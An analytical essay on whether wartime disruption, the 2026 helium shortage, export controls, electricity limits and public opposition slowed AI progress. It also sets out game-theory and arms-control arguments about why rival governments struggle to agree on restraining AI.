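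Field blames the sudden change in what factories made. Companies that were good at making cars had to learn to make bombers, and soon after they did, the war ended and the orders stopped. Shortages led firms to hoard materials, and production lines kept stopping and starting. Field's book, *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, describes how enemy action also cut access to natural rubber and, on the East Coast, to petroleum.

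In *Learning by necessity*, Ilzetzki used archival records of wartime aircraft production and found that government orders raised productivity inside individual factories, mainly those already short of capacity. In a 2021 presentation of the work, he put the gain at 0.2% for each 1% rise in demand.

Both findings can be right. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, a response to discussion of the book, imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. Workers get steadily better at making B-24s, but when the factory switches to B-29s, they have to start learning again. Costs fall on each production line, yet productivity over the whole period may not rise.

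The example also shows why the numbers are open to dispute. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and economists have to judge how much of the difference reflected a better aircraft and how much reflected inflation. Field avoids the worst of this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. But Field has some support from a study of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups, which found that surges in defence spending lowered manufacturing productivity in the first few years.

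Field studied manufacturing as a whole, whereas Gross and Sampat studied technologies that the government had singled out. A war economy takes engineers, metal and fuel away from most activities to speed up a few. The effect on AI therefore depends on whether governments would favour it, and they probably would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Only months later, in November 2024, a congressional commission on China made such a programme its top recommendation.

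Unlike bombers, AI also has civilian customers. Manufacturers lost the know-how to build B-29s because demand collapsed after 1945, but companies would keep using better AI chips after a crisis had passed.

None of this helps a country that is losing a war on its own soil. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), Field describes the world of 1948, with Germany and much of Europe in ruins, Japan prostrate and 20 million Soviet citizens dead. The United States had come through relatively unscathed. War can destroy the buildings, power supply and people that research needs, so the American record is a poor guide to what war does to science in general. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped lead the United States to build one, while Germany ended the war without a bomb and with little of its economy left.

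A country can waste its scientists in wartime even if it is never invaded. Gross and Sampat note that the First World War disrupted American universities and companies by drawing researchers out of their laboratories. In the Second World War, the American research office instead paid researchers to work in universities and firms.

### Private wealth in place of public consent

Large projects used to need a government. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is about six times as much, although some of it is unrelated to AI.

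This complicates the argument that inequality will hold AI back. Concentrated wealth may provoke a backlash, but it also lets a few executives finance enormous projects without asking voters, most of whom might prefer to spend the money on something else. The War Department got its money in 1944 by keeping Congress uninformed, but in 2026 four companies can openly spend many times as much without a congressional vote.

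They still need investors. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, lenders and shareholders, and lenders and shareholders can lose confidence faster than a government at war. Supply can also limit spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

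Government funding therefore adds less than it did in 1942, but governments can still override rules, give AI priority for scarce equipment, and make competitors pool their resources.

### When rivalry helps and when it hurts

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could, by the end of 2027, train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The project would have to combine American AI companies' computing power and spend at the rate of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It might need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use, but the government could use emergency powers to give it priority. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and did not predict that such a project would happen.

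About one year of that gain would come from pooling alone, which would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. The rest depends on new chips. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips while increasing the incentive to press ahead.

Their numbers allow a rough estimate of which effect would win. Suppose fighting stops all deliveries of new chips for *D* years, the government responds by pooling the existing ones, and computing power for the largest models would otherwise have grown fourfold each year. When deliveries resume, the pooled project has about

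4.5 / 4^*D*

times the computing power that the leading company would have had in peacetime. After three months it is more than three times as much. The two are level at about 13 months, and after three years the project has only 7% of what it would have had. This treats pooling as instant and says nothing about better algorithms, but it shows how quickly a loss of supply could overwhelm the benefits of urgency.

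The last century's successes came from places that war did not reach. The Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee and Washington state were far from the fighting, and no Cold War fighting reached the American chip industry. Today's most important chip factories are in Taiwan, where the United States and China are most likely to fight. Users of a small play-money forecasting market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that such a war would speed up AI at 18%, but so few people bet that the figure deserves little weight.

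The length of the conflict matters even where supplies are safe. A war of a few weeks ends before a crash programme can deliver anything, while a war that lasts for years uses up the money and people that research needs. A long rivalry without direct fighting is much better for research, since it gives companies years of dependable orders and does not destroy their factories. But that support can be temporary. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, and then fell almost as fast as it had risen.

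## What war, export controls, power shortages and public opposition have done to AI progress

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran is a partial test of the division argument. It cut chip factories off from much of the helium they need and put data centres out of action. In the same year, Washington tightened chip export controls, developers waited for grid connections, and most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. If pressures like these can derail AI progress within months, some sign should have appeared by December.

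### From a Qatari gas plant to Taiwan's chip factories

Helium is mainly a by-product of natural gas processing. The top producers are the United States, Qatar and Russia, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

Chipmakers use helium to carry away heat that would damage the chips. When a factory etches circuits into a silicon wafer, for example, helium flows behind the wafer and takes the heat to a cooled plate. The gas has to conduct heat well without reacting with anything, and few gases can. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

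The helium shortage began on 2 March, when attacks hit two industrial sites belonging to QatarEnergy, the state energy company. Qatar's defence ministry said Iran launched drones at one of the company's facilities. QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas (LNG) and associated products, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). Helium comes from the same plants, so its production stopped too. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, so Qatar could not have shipped much helium even from undamaged plants.

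Missile strikes on 18 and 19 March then did more lasting damage, hitting two of QatarEnergy's 14 LNG production units, which accounted for 17% of its export capacity. The company expected repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). In a notice to the London Stock Exchange, quoted in Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts*, it said the attacks had also materially reduced its helium output. Reopening the strait would therefore restore most, but not all, of Qatar's helium supply.

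Estimates of the lost helium supply depend on how long people expect the strait to stay closed. In March, Anish Kapadia of the consultancy AKAP Energy estimated that the world could lose about 11% of its supply in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*. By November the strait had been shut for months, and Marketplace reported that about 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the war began, which is everything Qatar normally supplies.

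Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. No other major buyer was as exposed, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. For helium alone, Taiwan bought 69% from the Gulf states in 2024. South Korean manufacturers bought 55% of their helium from the Gulf states in 2025.

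Other governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the trouble in the Middle East to end quickly. This sequence fits the polycrisis account of how crises spread. A military strike disrupted shipping, which led two governments far from the Gulf to restrict their helium exports.

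### How chipmakers coped

The helium shortage does not appear to have closed any chip factories. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, had said in March that it had several suppliers and enough in stock. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips in Minnesota, has three suppliers, only one of which rationed deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

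Chipmakers also have an advantage over other users, because a small amount of helium helps to make a very valuable product. Suppose, for illustration, that they use a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid everyone else. If 30% of the supply were lost, the remaining 70% would still be almost three times what they need, and the shortage would fall on other uses, such as party balloons and laboratory research.

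Contracts, shipping and purity requirements make the real helium market less flexible than that. Companies also cannot store enough to last for years, because liquid helium slowly boils away. If stocks have covered part of the gap so far, factories could still run short in 2027 as those stocks run down.

Asian chipmakers' switch to American helium created a new dependence. Wang (2026) warned about this in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* at the end of July, a few months into the shift. The United States no longer has a public reserve to fall back on, because it finished selling its federal helium system to a private company in 2024. On 23 October the Energy Department put helium on its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. Audrey Robertson, the official responsible, called helium a possible "single point of failure".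 One company plans a new processing plant in Wyoming, but it will not ease the present shortage.

### TSMC's results and the trend in capabilities

TSMC's sales should show whether the shortage held back AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about 51% higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars, but about 41% higher in US dollars because the Taiwan dollar had weakened. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so the 2026 figure was roughly $46.7 billion.

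That was more than the company had expected. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, managers forecast between $44.6 billion and $45.8 billion. By then the helium shortage had lasted four months, and China had announced its export ban six days earlier. The managers also raised the year's investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and said they foresaw no bottlenecks to their expansion plans.

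TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% to a record in the third quarter, according to Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The company kept a smaller share of its revenue after production costs than in the previous quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed this fall to growing shipments of the newest type of chip, an effect managers had predicted in July, so it doesn't necessarily reflect expensive helium.

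TSMC's revenue growth doesn't seem to have come from higher prices alone. Its July figures show that its factories ran closer to full capacity in the second quarter, after the strikes on Qatar, than in the first, which suggests that it was making more chips. The war may still have reduced sales slightly, since nobody can observe how much TSMC would have sold without it, but a loss large enough to derail AI would be visible in the figures.

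While components were scarce, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew by 20% between the first and second quarters, while its revenue from smartphones fell by 4%. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products. AI companies can pay more than phone buyers, so a general shortage may slow the rest of electronics before it slows AI.

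A shock to investors' confidence could work differently. Deutscher (2026) reports in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* that TSMC's shares fell in a sell-off of AI stocks on 15 October, the day it announced its record profit. Taiwan's stock market closed down 3.41%. Strong sales evidently do not protect the industry from a change in investors' mood, although one bad day is not a depression.

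Chip sales are also only an input to AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, measures progress more directly. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. If anything, progress sped up in the year of the war.

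The index lags chip supply, however, because chips must be packaged, installed and tested before anyone can train a model on them, and training takes months more. Models released in autumn 2026 therefore ran largely on chips that TSMC made before the helium shortage or in its first months. If the shortage reduced chip output in the second half of 2026, benchmark scores would not reflect it until 2027.

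### Damage to data centres in the Gulf

The war damaged the AI industry's data centres more directly than its chip supply. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that one can fail without affecting the others, but the strikes knocked out two at once.

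Banks, payment processors and ride-hailing platforms lost service, according to The Next Web (2026). Iran later threatened the campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans to run some of its models, and on 2 April it claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government denied the claim.

Some of the damage was permanent. After six months, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In July, satellite images had shown damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had struck them with missiles. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

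Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in September, in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, that work nevertheless continued on the Abu Dhabi campus, which is meant to reach five gigawatts. Its developer expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. The Saudi company Humain was still planning more than six gigawatts. One security firm estimated that walls and server protection would add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, though it sells such products and has a reason to make them sound affordable.

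Foreign partners were more hesitant. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before while others waited. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, expected the big cloud companies to spread their sites more widely. He warned that the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from those companies.

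The losses were small for AI as a whole. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, nearly all of it outside the range of Iranian drones, and the customers known to have lost service were ordinary businesses. But the attacks showed that a middling military power can disable some of the world's most advanced data centres with cheap weapons. Such attacks would matter much more if a future war reached places where companies train their leading models.

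### Export controls

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies legally avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, since the chips never entered China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

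Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, may be among those hit hardest. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, the company would progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind each year.

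This is the largest slowdown anyone has forecast for a leading AI company as a result of the pressures of 2026, and it comes from a deliberate policy. It may not happen as forecast. The rule was about two weeks old at the start of December, and the government may grant licences or enforce it loosely. Moonshot could also get more out of its existing chips or buy Chinese ones.

Export controls are weak evidence for the division argument because they redistribute computing power without reducing it. TSMC cannot make chips fast enough to meet demand, so a chip that Moonshot cannot use will be used by someone else. In the same year as the rule on remote access, the Trump administration made it easier for some Emirati companies to buy advanced chips, as Fattah and colleagues note. Division between the United States and China has therefore slowed some of the companies trying to build transformative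 AI and left more chips for the rest.

In the long run, export controls may make AI harder to stop. They give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, and a world with two separate supply chains would have fewer choke points than today's.

### Electricity

Data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). In 2025 they used about 485 terawatt-hours, somewhat under 2%. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the agency now projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3% of world use, and expects AI to account for about three quarters of the increase.

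A terawatt-hour is hard to picture, so it helps to convert these totals into average power. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and

1,000 TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 114 gigawatts.

That is the steady output of about 114 large nuclear reactors, and it covers all the world's data centres. AI accounts for about 44 gigawatts of the growth between 2025 and 2030, which is much closer to the bottom than to the top of the very wide range Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for.

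The electricity shortage caused by AI is local rather than global. Companies want to put very large data centres in a few places, and power lines and substations take years to build. The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. It expects developers to abandon some of these projects. Slow grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a working unit.

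Even with these limits, the agency expects electricity use to double in five years, an increase of about 16% a year. That is fast for a power grid but much slower than the growth in computing power behind the largest models, which has been increasing several-fold each year. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, and AI can take a larger share of the electricity that data centres already use, but neither can continue indefinitely. Power shortages did not visibly slow AI in 2026, but they could more plausibly do so by the end of the decade, even without a war.

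### Public opposition

In an AP-NORC poll published in October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

Public opposition has most clearly affected individual building projects. Data Center Watch, which the security firm 10a Labs runs to track local campaigns, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects by early 2025, and another $98 billion in the second quarter of that year. Residents object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and, increasingly, higher electricity bills.

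These sums are large, but they overstate what AI companies lost. Most of the projects in the first count were delayed, not blocked, and a developer that one county turns away can apply to the next. Local opposition can raise costs and move a data centre a few hundred miles, but only national opposition can leave a developer with nowhere to build.

In the November 2026 US midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also argues that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

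The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the events of 2026 are little evidence of whether public anger can slow AI. Nothing that happened that year makes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 30% chance of derailment by regulation look too high, and the poll is a reason to think politicians could win votes by trying to slow AI.

### Losing helium and losing Taiwan's factories

The events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that any serious war will derail AI, but they provide almost no evidence about the most dangerous case, a war over Taiwan. Nobody attacked a chip factory that year, Iran does not make advanced chips, and the two countries that lead in AI were not fighting each other.

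Chipmakers could replace Qatar's helium because other countries already produced helium too. They needed new contracts and shipping routes, and most of the switch took about four months. Replacing Taiwan's factories would take far longer. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a new generation of chips and bring it into mass production, and five to seven years for the generation it plans to introduce in 2028.

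A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Measure each shock by the amount of chip production it costs, expressed in years of normal output:

lost output = average share of production lost × duration in years.

Even if the 30% cut in helium supply had reduced chip production by 30% for the whole four months, which would have been far worse than what happened, the loss would have been 0.30 × 4/12 = 0.1 years of output, or about five weeks. If Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips, a war stops all of that production, and factories elsewhere make up the gap steadily over five years, the average loss over that period is 45%. The total is 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 years of output, more than 20 times the helium loss. These inputs are illustrative, and rebuilding could easily take longer if the war also cut off machines and materials.

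The factories TSMC is building outside Taiwan will reduce the danger over time. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. But it is also building 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, so the island will remain the centre of the industry well into the period when many forecasters expect transformative AI.

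After the attack on Qatar, buyers in Asia found helium elsewhere within months, but the two gas units that Iranian missiles hit in March will be out of service until at least 2029. A damaged chip factory might take even longer to repair, because liquefying gas is a much older and better understood process than making a 2-nanometre chip.

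## The case that a divided world cannot agree to restrain AI

Wars, shortages and export controls did not stop companies from building more powerful AI in 2026. Slowing the technology will probably require governments to act deliberately, and a government that holds back alone may let a rival take the lead. Many people who study arms control doubt that rivals can solve this problem by agreement. They usually start from a simple game.

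### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. Suppose two governments must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table uses invented numbers to show what one government gets in each case.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
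|---|---|---|
| Restrain | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| Race | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Here, a government that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. More trust would not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

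But governments deal with each other for years, so each can punish the other later. Suppose both restrain their companies until one cheats, after which both race for ever. Let *δ* be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent restraint is then worth *R*/(1 − *δ*), while cheating is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

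*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. If governments discount the future only because the rivalry might end, they must expect it to last at least two years on average. If winning is worth 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89, and they must expect the rivalry to last at least nine and a half years on average.

Even 0.89 is too low if the prize is decisive. The formula assumes that the cheated government can respond by racing, which leaves the cheater with only *P* a year. A government whose AI could disable its rival's weapons would not have to fear that response. *P* then becomes whatever the winner gets each year after winning. If that is 3, the same as under restraint, the threshold is 17/17 = 1, and a government would have to care about next year as much as this one. If it is more than 3, no amount of patience is enough.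 A decisive prize therefore increases the temptation to cheat and ends the repeated game that made restraint worthwhile.

A known end date causes similar trouble. If both governments are sure that someone will win in 2030, neither has a reason to hold back in the final year, since there is no later year to punish cheating. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the present. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that real people cooperate in long games until close to the end, and that slight doubts about how the other player reasons can sustain cooperation. Also, nobody knows when the AI race will end or whether it will have a single winner.

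Experiments suggest that passing the threshold makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Among people playing their fifteenth repeated game, 17% cooperated in the first round when the weight on the future was below the threshold, and 53% when it was above.

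One reason so many people refuse to cooperate is that they fear being the only one who does. That outcome, *S*, does not appear in the threshold formula. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate until cheated or never to cooperate at all. Cooperation then pays only if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*) / (*T* − *S*).

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.6. If losing the race would be a catastrophe worth −20, it rises to 0.92, even though winning is still worth only 5. Fear of a rival winning can therefore keep governments from restraining AI even when they have no great ambition to win themselves. Laboratory games played for money are a poor guide to exactly how governments would behave, but governments have at least as much reason as the players to worry about being cheated.

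### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which AI teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

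Take a team that does not know anyone's capability, including its own. If it reduces its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and it values winning over losing by *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The benefit and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this number is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

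Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *µ* to 1 gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

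More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop just enough precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether taking a risk would change the result. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, because a leading team that sees a wide gap can be careful without losing its lead.

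The danger also depends on *µ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When skill matters a great deal, a team gains little by cutting corners. With *µ* at 2, two teams choose complete safety even at maximum enmity if neither knows its own capability or the other's.

These high numbers depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the first AI decides the outcome permanently, so a careful team cannot catch up and nobody can correct the winner's mistakes. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. No government inspects the teams, and they cannot make a deal. Dropping any of these assumptions could lower the risk. But the teams in the model also judge the danger correctly, and real developers who underestimated it would take even fewer precautions. The model is therefore good evidence that competition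 can make well-informed people reckless, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely an AI disaster is.

A more divided world probably means more enmity and may also mean more teams. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that governments' fear of relying on others for important technology could bring more countries into a race usually described as between the United States and China.

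Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can make the race safer but makes an agreement to end the race harder to reach.

### Inspectors learn too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Rivals could save most of that money by negotiating the same settlement they would reach by arming. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is keeping a deal by letting inspectors in.

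In their formal model, if inspection revealed whether a state was cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the other side would notice cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal. Signing would leave neither side weaker, and both would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, detecting cheating quickly can sustain cooperation. Suppose a government gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.5, but inspectors would catch it cheating within a month. Each round of the game then lasts a month, and the weight on the next round is 0.5^(1/12), or about 0.94. That is above the 0.89 needed when winning is worth 20. The calculation works only if the gains from cheating build up gradually, because monthly inspections would come too late if a month's head start could win the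 race.

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. The inspected state must therefore be open enough for the other side to detect cheating, but not so open that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security, so an inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction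 as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The same problem helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft, since spies could count battleships from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. But they studied three settings, chosen for variety, and so few cases cannot show how often secrecy is the main obstacle.

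By their criteria, AI should be among the hardest technologies to inspect. Inspection is hardest when a capability is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and located near other secrets. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, so an inspector with full access to the weights could copy the model. Governments also want to keep the civilian benefits of the technologies they limit, a difficulty that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds with almost all technology. The largest data centres are at least easy to see from space, although a satellite picture does not show what their chips are computing.

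Detecting violations also achieves little if nobody responds to them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have broken them, to protect the negotiating process. It also doubts that hostile states will ever limit the weapons they consider essential to their goals. If the institute is right, the threat of punishment in the repeated game is partly empty. But the threat may be more believable for AI than for missiles, because companies losing money under the limits would be eager to start racing again.

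### Chatham House's four barriers

The most detailed recent case that governments cannot agree on AI comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible under present conditions. The paper came out before that September's summit between the United States and China.

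The first argument is that geopolitical deadlock prevents agreement. On this view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies, since it can regulate them itself and its government currently prefers to shield them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Most other countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to it than about strict rules.

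International institutions are too weak to break this deadlock. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, but the UN generally cannot overrule its members on technology, and because it works by consensus, its texts tend to commit governments to little. The United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization and climate agreements.

Companies have far more money and expertise than the agencies that would have to supervise them. Chatham House contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. The comparison is a little unfair because regulators do not need to build data centres, but they do need computing power and specialists to test advanced models. Most have too little of either, so they rely on what developers choose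 to tell them.

The last barrier Wilkinson and colleagues describe is the loss of shared facts. Trust in governments, the media and scientists has fallen, and countries disagree about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A treaty is hard to enforce if its members cannot agree on whether one of them has broken it. This barrier looks weaker than the others. Fattahi (2026) notes that more than 30 countries backed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, although backing a report is much easier than accepting limits.

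### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress toward international agreement may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too harmful. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital requirements for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

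The response to the financial crisis was fast partly because all the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers they needed. COVID-19 struck almost every country too, but governments improvised, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat their disjointed response as a warning. They want governments to draft treaties and agree which risks are unacceptable before a crisis, and to give AI safety institutes formal emergency roles. They stress that crises do not reliably produce good rules and that the opportunity to make them passes as attention moves elsewhere.

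Chernobyl may be a misleading precedent for AI. No government wanted a reactor that could explode, so they all drew much the same lesson from the accident, but they could draw opposite lessons from an AI crisis. If one country used AI to shut down another's power grid, some governments might call for limits while others rushed to acquire the same ability, much as the Soviet Union sped up its atomic programme after Hiroshima. Nobody can arrange the kind of crisis that would be useful, one serious enough to change minds but mild enough to leave governments able to act.

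### Which obstacles could change

Some obstacles would outlast any particular leader. No world government exists to force the United States or China to keep a treaty. Model weights will remain easy to copy, and hospitals and armies will continue to use the same chips. Better technology may make inspections less intrusive, but some conflict between inspection and secrecy will probably remain.

Much of the deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe depends instead on current policy. A different American government could regulate its AI companies, rejoin international bodies and pay for better-equipped regulators. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. But a new leader might be more hostile than the last.

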